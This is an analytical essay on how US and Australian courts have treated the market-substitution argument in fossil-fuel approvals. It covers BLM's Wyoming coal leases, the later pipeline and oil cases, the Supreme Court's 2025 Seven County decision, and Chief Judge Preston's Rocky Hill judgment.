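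The judges held that BLM could not assume other mines would replace all of the coal, but did not say how much they would replace. The groups had cited *Mid States* (2003), a rail case from another federal appeals court. The judges declined to rely on it because the agency in that case had ignored the effects of burning more coal, whereas BLM had analysed them irrationally.

The court left the leases in place, partly because companies were already mining three of the four (BLM had never sold the other, North Hilight). The panel also noted that the challenge was narrow and that neither side had addressed what should happen to leases already issued. It did not rule on BLM's claim that it would have approved the leases anyway, because BLM had failed to raise it in the district court, so an agency that raises that defence there could still try it.

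### BLM's second attempt

In November 2017 the district court ordered the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to revise its analysis. The following July, BLM published a draft, the *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018). It contained far more data than the 2010 study but reached nearly the same conclusion, that refusing the leases "would not significantly affect nationwide greenhouse gas emissions". BLM now acknowledged that another fuel might replace some of the coal, but it did not estimate how much. Nor did it say how many tons of carbon dioxide it would consider significant.

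The draft relied heavily on studies showing that demand for coal is "own-price inelastic". Inelastic demand still falls when the price rises, but by a smaller percentage. EIA's 2008 forecast, for example, implied an elasticity of about −0.3, which means that a 10% price rise would cut coal use by about 3%. BLM also described a newer EIA forecast in which high coal costs reduced coal's share of US electricity in 2035 from 43.8% to 41.0%, and called the effect slight. Applied to the total generation in each scenario, those shares mean about 7.5% less power from coal.

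BLM did address the court's complaint about supply, concluding that existing mines could feasibly cover the loss. It reported that US mines could have produced 1,372.9 million tons in 2008, when the country used 1,120.5 million. But the capacity figure includes the two mines in question, whose actual 2008 output BLM now put at 186.2 million tons, well below the 230 million used in the case. Without those 186.2 million tons, the remaining mines would have had to run at about 94% of capacity to meet US consumption, before any exports, when the national rate that year was about 85%. They might have managed it, especially as some rival coal holds more heat per ton, but it's hard to believe they would have done so at the old price. BLM also pointed to 205 million tons of stockpiled coal, which is only about a year of the two mines' output.

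BLM also argued that the market would have plenty of time to adjust, because the mines had about ten years of coal left in 2008. Ten years is enough for other mines to expand, but it is also enough for a utility to replace an old coal plant with a gas one, which makes demand more responsive to price.

BLM then cited what happened after the sales as evidence that the leases had not increased emissions. The average price of Wyoming coal rose slightly, from $13.56 a ton in 2011 to $14.24 in 2012, and US coal production and power-sector emissions fell over the following years. But this compares the years before and after the sales, whereas the question was what would have happened in the later years without the leases. Cheap shale gas was reducing coal use throughout the period, which would hide any effect of the leases. BLM had also described the tracts as a way of extending the life of existing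 mines, so there was no reason to expect production to jump when it sold them.

The shale boom also damaged BLM's case because it showed that electricity producers respond to relative fuel prices more than BLM's original reasoning allowed for. BLM argued that coal plants have limited ability to change fuel, which is true of a single plant. But it also described how utilities had shifted generation from coal plants to underused gas plants once gas became cheap. In 2010, EIA forecast that coal would supply about 47% of US electricity in 2017, but the actual share was 30%.

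BLM explained that NEMS was too cumbersome and costly to run for individual leases. The model divides US coal supply into 14 regions and does not separate federal coal from state or private coal, so it could not show private mines replacing federal ones. These objections are reasonable for a small lease but weaker for leases that supplied nearly a fifth of national output. The court also had not asked BLM to run the model.

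WildEarth Guardians accused the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) of rubber-stamping the coal again. BLM later finalized its environmental assessment and said in *BLM Wyoming finalizes environmental assessment on Wright Area coal leasing decisions* that the new analysis resolved the deficiencies the court had identified. Companies were still mining the three tracts they had leased.

### What happened to the mines

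Combined output at the two mines fell 44% between 2014 and 2023, but the decline began before the 2017 ruling. In 2014, North Antelope Rochelle produced a record 118 million tons and Black Thunder produced 101 million, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Peabody And Arch/Core Mines Dominate PRB Coal* (2025). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2017* lists 101.6 million and 70.5 million tons for 2017, and its *Annual Coal Report 2023* lists 62.0 million and 60.6 million for 2023.

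The rest of the industry shrank too. Wyoming Public Media's *2025 is projected to be Wyoming's second worst coal production year* (2025) reported that the state was on course to produce about 200 million tons of coal that year, down from 466 million in 2008. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. production of all types of coal has declined* (2025) attributes the national decline to rising mining costs, stricter environmental rules and competition from other sources of power.

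BLM had expected the two disputed Porcupine tracts to add about 11 years to the life of the North Antelope Rochelle mine, but at the mine's slower 2023 rate, the same coal would last about 18 years.

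## How far does the US rule reach, and what did the Supreme Court change in 2025?

The 2017 ruling on BLM's coal leases binds federal judges in only six states, including Wyoming, Colorado and Utah. Judges elsewhere have rejected similar reasoning, both before and since, but the agencies had not all made the same mistake. Some never examined how a project would affect fuel use, while others did but got the economics wrong. This difference has mattered more since May 2025, when the Supreme Court relaxed agencies' duty to examine such effects.

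### Railways and mine expansions

*Mid States Coalition for Progress v. Surface Transportation Board* (2003) concerned a new line that the Dakota, Minnesota and Eastern Railroad wanted to build into the Powder River Basin, so that it could carry low-sulphur coal to power stations by a shorter route. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, approved the line without studying whether cheaper delivery would lead utilities to burn more coal. The company argued that utilities would burn the same coal anyway and that only the route would change. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, found it illogical to suppose that making coal cheaper and easier to get would leave demand unchanged. The judges added that an agency can't ignore a kind of effect it expects merely because it doesn't know how large the effect will be.

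The Board then used NEMS, the government's energy model, to produce the forecast that the railway's opponents had won in court. It found that the line would have only a small effect on coal use and emissions, and approved it again. The same court upheld that approval in *Mayo Foundation v. Surface Transportation Board* (2006). In *WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* (2013), Judge Henderson cited *Mayo* as authority that regional and national modelling is enough when local modelling isn't feasible.

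Two district courts applied the same economics to single mines. The operator of the West Elk mine in Colorado wanted to expand it beneath roadless national forest, and the agencies reasoned that if the coal stayed in the ground, customers would buy the same amount elsewhere. In *High Country Conservation Advocates v. United States Forest Service* (2014), a federal judge disagreed, reasoning that extra supply would make coal more attractive relative to other fuels, so utilities would burn some coal that would otherwise have stayed underground. West Elk was far smaller than the two Wyoming mines in the 2017 case, but the substitution rate hardly depends on a mine's size, so the judge was right not to accept its small size as a defence.

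In *Montana Environmental Information Center v. Office of Surface Mining* (2017), the federal mining office had counted the economic benefits of expanding the Bull Mountains mine in Montana while assuming that the same emissions would occur without the expansion. The judge found this illogical and said that it tilted the analysis in the mine's favour. If other mines would replace every ton, they would also hire miners and pay royalties, so most of the national economic benefit would disappear along with the emissions. An agency can still claim a local benefit, since the replacement jobs would probably be somewhere else, but it can't weigh gross benefits against net emissions.

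West Elk also shows that a win on substitution may settle little. The Colorado judge threw out both the lease changes and the exception that allowed road-building for coal in the forest. According to *High Country Conservation v. United States Forest Service* (Judge Lucero, 2020), the agencies then prepared new studies and approved both again. The environmental groups won a second time, on a different point, because the Forest Service had refused to examine an option that would have protected one of the three roadless areas and still left 128 million short tons of coal available. Its only stated reason was that the option made less coal available.

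### Offsets and foreign buyers

Gas pipelines raise a variant of the argument, because gas often displaces coal. In *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017), usually known as *Sabal Trail*, the planned pipeline would supply power plants in Florida. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, said the gas would partly replace dirtier fuel, and it did not estimate the plants' emissions. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, told FERC to estimate them or explain why it could not. A possible offset did not excuse FERC from making the estimate, because nobody can judge an offset without knowing the total it would reduce.

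BOEM did calculate the effect on emissions, but made a less obvious mistake. When the company Hilcorp proposed the Liberty oil project off Alaska's north coast, BOEM used MarketSim to compare emissions with and without it. BOEM concluded that the world would emit more if the oil stayed in the ground, because it expected dirtier foreign producers to supply the replacement. But the analysis left out the fall in foreign oil consumption that a higher price would cause.

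Leaving out foreign buyers can make blocking a project appear to raise emissions when it actually cuts them. Suppose a hypothetical field would yield 100 barrels, each causing 450 kg of carbon dioxide from the well to the exhaust pipe, while a replacement barrel causes 510 kg. If the government blocks the field, Americans use 10 fewer barrels and get the other 90 elsewhere. If all 90 are counted as new production, refusal avoids 45,000 kg but causes 45,900 kg, a net increase of 900 kg. But some of those 90 barrels would have gone to foreign buyers, who use less oil when the price rises. If they give up 25, producers pump only 65 new barrels, which cause 33,150 kg, and refusal cuts world emissions by nearly 12,000 kg. The two replacement rates, 90% and 65%, are close to what BOEM's own figures give for Gulf oil without and with foreign demand.

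In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states and Alaska, held that BOEM's omission of foreign oil consumption was arbitrary. The ruling led BOEM to include it in later estimates, although the judges would also have accepted a proper explanation of why BOEM could not produce a number. Their objection was narrower than the one in the 2017 coal case, because BOEM had not assumed complete replacement but had reported a result in favour of drilling while leaving out the term most likely to reverse it.

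BOEM had made the same omission before a large oil and gas lease sale in the Gulf of Mexico in 2021. In *Friends of the Earth v. Haaland* (2022), a federal district judge in Washington set the sale aside. Reed Smith's *DC Circuit pushes back against greenwashing*, a law firm's note on the ruling, reports that the sale covered more than 80 million acres and that the judge rejected the claim that foreign producers would replace the lost production with dirtier fuel. In August 2022 Congress ordered the government to issue the leases in the Inflation Reduction Act, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit vacated the judgment because the dispute was moot, without reviewing the judge's reasoning. Lawyers can still cite the opinion as persuasive, though the judgment no longer has legal force.

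A third case followed the same pattern at first. Willow is ConocoPhillips's oil project in the National Petroleum Reserve in northern Alaska. A district court threw out BLM's first approval in 2021, partly because BLM had not analysed emissions from foreign oil consumption. As Judge Nelson (2025) describes in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bureau of Land Management*, BLM then estimated how each version of the project would change oil consumption at home and abroad, and converted the changes into emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency called this the most transparent analysis of its kind it had seen. BLM approved Willow again in 2023.

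### Why some agencies won

When the Willow case reached the Ninth Circuit, the environmental groups no longer argued that BLM had left out foreign buyers. They argued instead that BLM had put emissions from a possible later oilfield nearby, holding around 75 million barrels, in the wrong part of the study. The judges rejected this argument because BLM had published an estimate and the rules didn't specify where in the study it had to appear.

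*WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* concerned leases that BLM approved in the same coal basin and period as those in the 2017 coal ruling. The court upheld BLM's study without discussing substitution, so the decision does not contradict the 2017 ruling or support an agency that assumes substitution. BLM had estimated the emissions of the Antelope mine and compared them with totals for Wyoming and the whole country. With the new leases, the mine's operations would account for 0.63% of the state's emissions. The groups challenging the leases wanted BLM to trace the emissions to particular climate harms and to add in eleven other lease applications. Judge Henderson held that climate science could not yet support the first request, and that most of the eleven applications were at too early a stage for BLM to foresee the outcome.

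The court below had discussed and accepted the substitution argument. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Salazar* (2012), the judge cited evidence from BLM's own decision document that leaving the coal unmined would not materially change how much energy people used. The groups replied that less supply means a higher price, and she faulted them for offering no evidence that the rise would be big enough to make anyone switch fuel.

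Five years later the Tenth Circuit relied on much the same economic principle to rule against BLM. The outcomes differed mainly because the two courts put the burden on different parties. The judge in Washington was deciding whether the groups had standing to raise climate change at all, so they had to show that the decision they were challenging caused them harm. The Tenth Circuit was deciding whether BLM's study supported the agency's conclusion. The evidence about the coal market was equally thin in both cases, so whichever side had to prove something about that market was likely to lose. The D.C. Circuit later made standing easier to establish by holding that people who suffer local pollution from a mine can challenge any flaw in the study, including its treatment of climate change.

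In *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Energy* (2017), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the department's approval of gas exports from the Freeport terminal in Texas. The department had compared the life-cycle emissions of American gas with those of coal and other gas in Europe and Asia, but said it could not predict which fuel the exports would displace in each country. The court accepted this. The department had claimed much less than BOEM did for Liberty. It published what it could estimate and admitted that the exports might compete with renewables as well as coal, whereas BOEM had used an incomplete calculation to argue that drilling was good for the climate.

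### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Surface Transportation Board was back in court over another fuel railway. A group of Utah counties wanted to build 88 miles of track to connect the Uinta Basin, which produces waxy crude oil, with the national rail network and Gulf Coast refineries. The Board studied the track in detail. It noted that the line would lead to more drilling and refining, but did not fully analyse the consequences because it regulated neither activity. The D.C. Circuit set aside the Board's approval in 2023.

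On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. Justice Kavanaugh (2025) wrote for five justices. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the other three, who agreed with the result but preferred a narrower reason. The majority changed the law, or at least its tone, in three ways.

In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies. A court should ask whether an agency's decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained", and should let the agency choose how much detail to include and how far to follow indirect effects. Judges should defer most when an agency makes a prediction.

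The majority also limited what an agency has to study. NEPA refers to the "proposed action", which Kavanaugh read as the project in front of the agency. If that project might lead someone to build another one, or to use an existing one more, the agency need not study the other project's effects, however foreseeable they are. He also reasoned that the Board had no authority over wells or refineries. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read these two reasons as alternatives, so an agency need not study another project's effects if that project is either separate or outside the agency's authority.

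Finally, the Court made it harder to overturn an approval because of a defective study. A court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think that the agency might have refused the project after a better study.

The decision leaves little of the duty that the Eighth Circuit imposed in *Mid States*. Both cases involved the same Board and a railway meant mainly to carry fossil fuel. The Board had to study what people would burn as a result under the 2003 ruling but not under the 2025 one. However, the Supreme Court did not endorse the economic argument that the Eighth Circuit had called illogical. Nobody in the Utah case claimed that other oil would replace the basin's oil barrel for barrel. According to Sotomayor's opinion, the Board had estimated that the extra oil could cause between 0.04% and 0.1% of world emissions, or up to about as much as Sweden emits. The Board argued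 that these emissions were real but outside its remit.

### Can an agency now leave the emissions out?

An agency that licenses transport can almost certainly leave separate projects at either end out of its environmental study. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a review by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, concludes that the Supreme Court effectively overruled *Sabal Trail*. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, describes another pipeline case in which the D.C. Circuit allowed FERC to end its study at the US border and ignore separate projects at either end. The D.C. Circuit had already excused FERC from studying exported gas because the Department of Energy controls exports.

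The position of agencies that lease coal and oil is less certain. BLM could argue that power stations are separate projects, often hundreds of miles from the mine, and that it does not regulate them. Kavanaugh's reference to the increased use of a separate project seems to fit a power station that burns more coal. Replying that burning is the whole point of a coal lease would not help much, because a member of the Surface Transportation Board made a similar objection about the Utah railway and it did not persuade the Supreme Court.

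The stronger reply is that BLM can decline to offer public coal for sale, whereas the Board could not have approved the track and kept the oil off it, because railways must carry any lawful cargo. Sotomayor wrote that an agency's duty to consider an effect grows with its authority to prevent it. On that view, a coal-leasing agency has to consider the effects of burning the coal. Even then, the answer would vary by statute. Judge Nelson points out that the law governing Alaska's petroleum reserve does not let the government withhold leases altogether, although it can attach conditions to them.

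Only three justices signed Sotomayor's opinion, and lower courts have so far tended to rule the other way. O'Connor and colleagues describe a March 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in Washington upheld a Forest Service study of a logging project that left out its effect on national carbon emissions. The Forest Service, unlike the railway board, was deciding how to use land it manages. The case suggests that judges will not confine *Seven County* to railways and pipelines, although it concerned logging rather than coal, and a district court ruling does not bind other courts. If BLM limited a study to the mine itself and gave a sensible reason, it would probably win in most courts today, but none of these rulings settles the point for a coal lease.

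Agencies have also won most NEPA cases more generally since *Seven County*. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, puts their success rate at 92% in the 13 cases it counted between that decision and the end of 2025. Challengers still have one argument, made by a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, that judges must defer to an agency's technical judgments but not to its reading of the law. Whether burning leased coal counts as an effect of the lease could be a question of law, although the Supreme Court treated the choice of where to stop the analysis as largely the agency's own.

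### Must an agency still support a claim of full substitution?

*Seven County* protects an agency's choice to leave emissions out of its study. Saying that a mine adds no emissions because rivals would supply the same coal is different, because the agency is then giving a reason for its decision, and the Supreme Court kept the requirement that reasons be rational. Under the general law on federal agencies, a decision is still arbitrary if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect a real difference of opinion. Both of the Tenth Circuit's objections in 2017, that BLM had no data and had contradicted itself, were of this sort.

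Agencies have lost on such grounds since the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. BLM lost the Willow appeal two weeks after the ruling. BLM had rejected several less harmful designs because they would leave profitable oil in the ground, then approved one that it conceded in court would do the same. Judge Nelson quoted the Supreme Court's new instructions on deference but still found the approval arbitrary because BLM had not explained the change.

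In February 2026 BLM lost again, over a plan for thousands of oil wells in Wyoming. According to ELR's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* (2026), it lost partly because it had dismissed options for slower drilling and lower emissions. Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming Oil Drilling Project Approvals Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026) adds that BLM had recognised that phased drilling would reduce emissions. Neither case was about substitution, but in both the court faulted BLM for ignoring something it had already said, much as in the 2017 coal case.

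The most relevant ruling on replacement favoured FERC. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, planned to replace a coal-fired unit at its Cumberland plant with a gas turbine, and FERC approved a 32-mile pipeline to supply it. FERC credited the pipeline with the resulting emissions reduction. But FERC also assumed, in its no-action alternative, that the turbine would replace the coal unit even without this pipeline, because somebody would build another pipeline. The Sierra Club objected that a pipeline can't cause a reduction that would happen anyway.

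Judge Walker (2025), in *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, rejected the objection. He held that it was reasonable to expect another pipeline, and that FERC might have been clearer about the assumption but did not have to be. The evidence was thin compared with a market model, but specific. TVA had promised to buy all of the pipeline's capacity for 20 years, and had said it would have to keep running the coal units if it could not replace them. One identified customer with a duty to supply electricity is much easier to predict than thousands of coal buyers and sellers, so the ruling doesn't show that a court would accept the same assumption about a mine.

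Judge Walker's reasoning on causation makes perfect substitution harder to use as a defence. Under that defence's logic, a pipeline deserves no credit for reducing emissions if another would have delivered the same gas. To let FERC claim the credit, Judge Walker reasoned that alternative projects can lead to the same outcome and each still count as its legal cause. By the same reasoning, a coal mine is a legal cause of its emissions even if a rival would have caused identical ones. The court did not draw this conclusion, and it was deciding only whether FERC had been reasonable. The Sierra Club was also inconsistent, since it wanted FERC to count the turbine's emissions as an effect of the pipeline but not the closure of the coal unit. Still, an agency that credits a project with benefits another would have delivered will find it hard to dismiss the project's harms on the grounds that another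 would have caused them.

All three judges joined that part of the opinion, but they disagreed about how much of the older law survived. The Climate Litigation Database quotes the opinion's conclusion that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be. According to an article in the National Law Review, Judge Pillard did not join that passage or the discussion of how far *Seven County* limits FERC's duty to study a power plant alongside a pipeline. The article suggests that the court's judges may still disagree about *Sabal Trail*.

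BLM's two attempts to justify its Wyoming leases suggest which explanations courts will now accept. The 2010 version had no data behind it and should still fail. The 2018 version was weakly argued but cited evidence, so a judge who follows *Seven County* would probably defer to the agency despite the weaknesses. The foreign-consumption error falls somewhere between the two. BOEM could now argue that foreign consumption is outside the scope of its study, but if it leaves that consumption out, the study doesn't support telling the public that drilling lowers world emissions.

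Even a successful challenge may achieve less than before. If an agency tells the trial court that it would have approved the project whatever the emissions (a defence BLM raised too late in the 2017 case), it can now cite the Supreme Court to argue that the approval should stand. The Ninth Circuit left the Willow approval in place while BLM supplied the missing explanation, although one judge dissented on that point. This outcome isn't automatic, and in the Wyoming drilling case the judge threw out the environmental study.

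### The new procedures

The rules that many of these rulings relied on are also no longer in force. For decades, regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, required agencies to consider indirect and cumulative effects and set out what to do when information was missing. The Trump administration rescinded them in early 2025 and, according to O'Connor and colleagues, confirmed this with a final rule in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures. Studies under these procedures take time to finish and longer to reach a court, so most rulings so far concern studies that agencies began under the old rules.

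Congress had already amended NEPA in 2023. The amendments limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years, which leaves less room for modelling a world fuel market. Congress kept the no-action alternative and asked agencies to analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. An agency could use that wording to argue that refusing a project would bring in dirtier fuel from elsewhere, as BOEM argued for Liberty.

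The Interior Department, which includes both BLM and BOEM, has gone further and exempted draft impact statements from public comment. Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI* reports that two environmental groups have sued over the change and will find it hard to win after *Seven County*. Comments matter in substitution cases. In the 2017 case, the groups could argue their point about coal prices because they had raised it in comments, and they lost their argument about modelling partly because they had not raised it there. Without a draft to comment on, opponents may not see an agency's assumption about replacement until the agency has made its decision.

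*Seven County* protects agencies that approve projects but offers much less guidance on refusals. In a footnote, Kavanaugh observed that a company denied approval can still sue, arguing that the agency gave environmental harm too much weight or had no power to consider it. The company could also use the substitution argument to claim that the refusal achieved nothing. The outcome would then depend on the statute that gave the agency its powers, because NEPA neither requires nor authorises refusal.

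## What did the Rocky Hill judgment decide?

On 8 February 2019 Chief Judge Brian Preston refused consent for the Rocky Hill coal mine and rejected the market substitution argument on two separate grounds. He found that the company had not proved that other mines would replace its coal. He also held that if a mine's emissions are unacceptable, the chance that another mine would cause the same emissions is no reason to approve it. The second ground has no real counterpart in the US coal rulings, where judges were only reviewing an agency's reasoning.

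### The mine and the appeal

Gloucester Resources wanted to dig 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years from an open-cut mine beside Gloucester, a country town in a scenic valley on the mid-north coast of New South Wales. Most of it would have been coking coal, which steelmakers use, rather than the thermal coal that power stations burn. The mine would have been about a third of the average size for the state. The company's estimates of the mine's emissions across the three scopes add up to about 38.1 million tonnes, but Preston used a total of "at least" 37.8 million.

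The state's Planning Assessment Commission had refused the mine in December 2017 because it conflicted with the zoning, would spoil the view and was not in the public interest. *The Rocky Hill decision* (Hughes, 2019) points out that the commission did not mention greenhouse gases. The company then brought a merits appeal, so Preston had to decide the application in the minister's place.

The minister opposed the mine on local grounds. Climate change came into the case only because the court allowed a residents' group, Groundswell Gloucester, to join as a party. The group's lawyers had complained that the appeal gave the company "a second bite of the cherry", which opponents of mines seldom get. But the appeal also allowed the group to call a climate scientist and an energy analyst.

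### The company's case

Gloucester Resources accepted that emissions had to fall quickly but denied that this required refusing the Rocky Hill mine. It argued that cuts elsewhere, or extra carbon taken up by forests and soils, could balance the mine's emissions. Its economist, Brian Fisher, added that governments should cut emissions where it is cheapest, and that blocking the mine would cost roughly 100 times as much per tonne as the federal government was then paying for cuts.

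The substitution argument depended on demand for steel. Fisher told the court that steelmakers had few alternatives to coking coal and that India and other Asian countries would need more steel as they industrialised. He argued that without Australian coal, investors would turn to countries such as India and Indonesia, where mines might face weaker environmental rules (the leakage argument). He also said that Australian coking coal was among the best in the world, so a steelworks needed less of it for each tonne of steel. In terms of the earlier formula, he was claiming a very high substitution rate and dirtier replacement coal.

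The company had reasonable evidence that demand for coking coal would last. In 2016 steelmakers used it to make 74% of the world's steel. Most of the rest came from electric furnaces that melt scrap, and the supply of scrap limits how far that method can grow. Mr Manley, a geologist from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, forecast that seaborne trade in coking coal would grow from 300 million tonnes a year to 370 million by 2035, mostly because of India.

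Tim Buckley, an energy analyst called by Groundswell Gloucester, objected that this forecast left out the policies governments would need to meet the Paris Agreement. He preferred an International Energy Agency scenario that was broadly consistent with an even chance of holding warming to 2°C. In that scenario, coking coal use falls by 39% between 2016 and 2040. He also described new ways of making steel, including a Swedish project that uses hydrogen. Manley replied that the agency had not explained how the world would achieve the scenario, and that the new methods would not spread widely during the mine's life. Preston took a middle view at paragraph 547, accepting that steelmakers would probably still want coking coal while Rocky Hill was operating.

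Most of this evidence concerned how much coking coal the world would use, which does not show how much less it would use without one mine. The scarcity of alternatives to coking coal helps the company's case because it raises the substitution rate, but the company did not show how far rivals would expand or what their coal would cost.

### Had the company proved replacement?

Preston dealt with leakage first. At paragraph 536 he noted that Manley and Buckley, who disagreed about much else, agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet current and likely future demand. That included demand for high-fluidity coal like Rocky Hill's, which helps bind other coals into strong coke. He later named 13 Australian mines that produced such coal. The replacement coal would therefore be similar and come from mines with the same standards, and production was unlikely to move abroad. He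 added that in *Urgenda* in 2018, the Hague Court of Appeal had rejected the Dutch government's similar unproved claim that deeper emissions cuts would drive companies to other countries.

On market substitution, he found no certainty at paragraph 538 that new mines in India, Indonesia or elsewhere would supply the missing coal, since governments were acting to reduce both greenhouse gases and air pollution. India, for example, had imposed a tax on all coal, including coking coal. At paragraph 539 he added that nobody could assume other governments would approve a replacement mine. Developed countries are responsible under the climate treaties for leading emissions cuts, and India or Indonesia might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. At paragraph 540 he noted that developing countries had also made commitments under the Paris Agreement and might refuse new mines to help meet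 them.

The treaties give rich countries a duty to lead, but whether others would follow is a prediction. Preston cited no evidence that refusing one Australian mine had ever changed a decision in India. He used the possibility that others would follow only to show that the company's forecast was not certain. That is a weak test, because replacement can be likely without being certain. A decision-maker who ignores replacement unless it is certain will usually overstate a mine's net emissions.

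Preston's reasoning is stronger in paragraph 541, where he said that replacement would depend on supply, demand and the difference in price between Rocky Hill's coal and its rivals', and that without evidence about these factors he could not assume it would happen. The company had asked him to treat the mine's emissions as if they would occur anyway, so it was fair to expect the company to supply that evidence.

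He supported this with the Tenth Circuit's 2017 ruling on BLM's Wyoming leases, which he summarised at paragraphs 542 to 544. That ruling's point about missing evidence fits Rocky Hill well, but its conclusion that perfect substitution was irrational fits less well, because BLM had itself said that the replacement coal would cost more, and Preston made no such finding about Rocky Hill's rivals. Earlier in the judgment he had also relied on several US cases, including the Montana mine expansion ruling, to support counting the emissions from burning a project's fuel. None of these cases bound him, and he used them to support conclusions he had reached under New South Wales law.

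His answer to leakage is also in tension with his answer to market substitution. If 13 Australian mines already produce similar coal and can meet demand, they could plausibly replace Rocky Hill's output, and whether India would approve a new mine matters much less. Preston relied on the same spare supply again at paragraph 548 to show that the world could make its steel without Rocky Hill.

The two findings can both be true. Mines that can supply more coal may do so only at a higher price, and the company had argued specifically that new foreign mines would replace Rocky Hill's coal. But the evidence Preston accepted is consistent with a fairly high substitution rate, which would mean that refusing Rocky Hill would avoid only a small part of its gross emissions. Nobody gave the court an estimate of the rate, so the mine's net emissions remain unknown.

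### Why possible replacement was no reason to approve

At paragraph 545, Preston identified what he called a logical flaw in the market substitution argument. The flaw does not depend on the state of the coal market. He reasoned that if a development would cause an unacceptable environmental impact, that impact "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused", even if another development might cause it too.

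He had already used similar reasoning against the claim that governments could cut emissions more cheaply elsewhere. At paragraph 533 he said that once a decision-maker has concluded that a mine's emissions justify refusing it, it would be irrational to approve the mine because other people could make cheaper cuts. He was willing to credit measures that the applicant bound itself to take, unlike cuts that others might make. At paragraph 530 he said that a company could commit to capturing its emissions or planting forests to offset them, but Gloucester Resources had offered nothing specific.

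It's unclear whether paragraph 545 applies when another mine would certainly replace the rejected one. Preston described the rival mine as "hypothetical" and "uncertain" each time he set out the principle, which suggests that a rival certain to be built might be treated differently. But his statement that the harm is unacceptable wherever it occurs isn't limited to uncertain rivals. He did not have to settle the question, because he had already found that replacement was uncertain.

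The reasoning also starts from the premise that the mine's impact is already unacceptable. A developer will object that if rivals would replace every tonne of its coal, the mine has no impact on the climate to judge. Preston's answer works only if the decision-maker assesses the mine's gross emissions first and asks about replacement afterwards.

New South Wales law gave the judge good grounds for that order, because the state's mining policy and planning act directed him to consider the emissions and impacts of the development itself. He also cited a 2004 Federal Court ruling that a dam's impacts could include those of the farms that would use its water. These rules allowed him to count the emissions from foreign steelworks, but they did not set how much weight those emissions should have or make the likely behaviour of rivals irrelevant.

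### The carbon budget and the mine's small share

Groundswell Gloucester's climate case relied on Will Steffen, an earth systems scientist at the Australian National University, and on the idea of a carbon budget. Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total. Steffen gave the court this calculation for a 66% chance of staying within 2°C, in billions of tonnes of carbon:

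| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total budget since 1870 | 1,000 |
| Allowance for other greenhouse gases | −210 |
| Emissions up to the end of 2017 | −575 |
| Remaining budget | 215 |

The world was emitting about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so the budget would last 21 or 22 years. Steffen also cited a 2015 study in *Nature*, which estimated that burning all existing fossil fuel reserves would emit 780 billion tonnes against a budget of 300 billion. By its figures, more than 90% of Australia's coal reserves had to stay in the ground. Already operating or approved mines and wells would use up the whole budget, so Steffen concluded that governments should approve no new ones, however small.

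Rocky Hill's emissions would have been small compared with the remaining carbon budget. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the budget was about 788 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The mine's 37.8 million tonnes would have used about 0.005% of that, or as much as the world then emitted in nine hours.

Preston held at paragraph 515 that the small share did not matter, because climate change comes from a vast number of sources, nearly all of them small, and governments can only deal with it by acting on those sources one at a time. He drew support from two earlier cases. In 2007 the US Supreme Court had rejected a federal agency's claim that its contribution was too small to challenge in court. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch appeal judges had said that no court could offer an effective remedy if every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

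The carbon budget is a good answer to the objection that the mine's emissions are too small to matter, because every extra tonne uses up some of what is left. It doesn't answer the market substitution argument, because the budget would shrink just as fast if a Queensland mine sold the same coal to the same steelworks. Steffen's claim that opening a new reserve increases emissions assumes that at least some of its coal adds to what the world burns, which the company disputed. The budget does show why the emissions are harmful, and why refusing the mine would help even if other mines replaced most of its coal.

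Preston accepted most of Steffen's science but declined to adopt a rule against new mines. At paragraph 552 he objected that such a rule assumes every existing and approved mine will continue, and gives those mines priority only because they came first. He preferred to judge each proposal on its merits, and described two grounds for refusal. A mine might be so large that refusing it would make a meaningful difference to the climate. Among mines with similar emissions, a government could also sensibly refuse those that do the most other harm.

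The comparison between mines remains valid even if other mines would replace all of the coal. Suppose the world will burn a fixed amount of coking coal over the next 16 years. Refusing a mine next to a tourist town, and letting existing mines supply the coal, would leave emissions unchanged but spare the town. Preston did not put it this way, but the company could therefore have lost the case even if he had accepted its substitution argument.

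### What the refusal rested on

Preston said at paragraph 556 that the mine's planning, visual and social harms "alone" justified refusal. Its emissions were a further reason, but he called the local harms the better reason.

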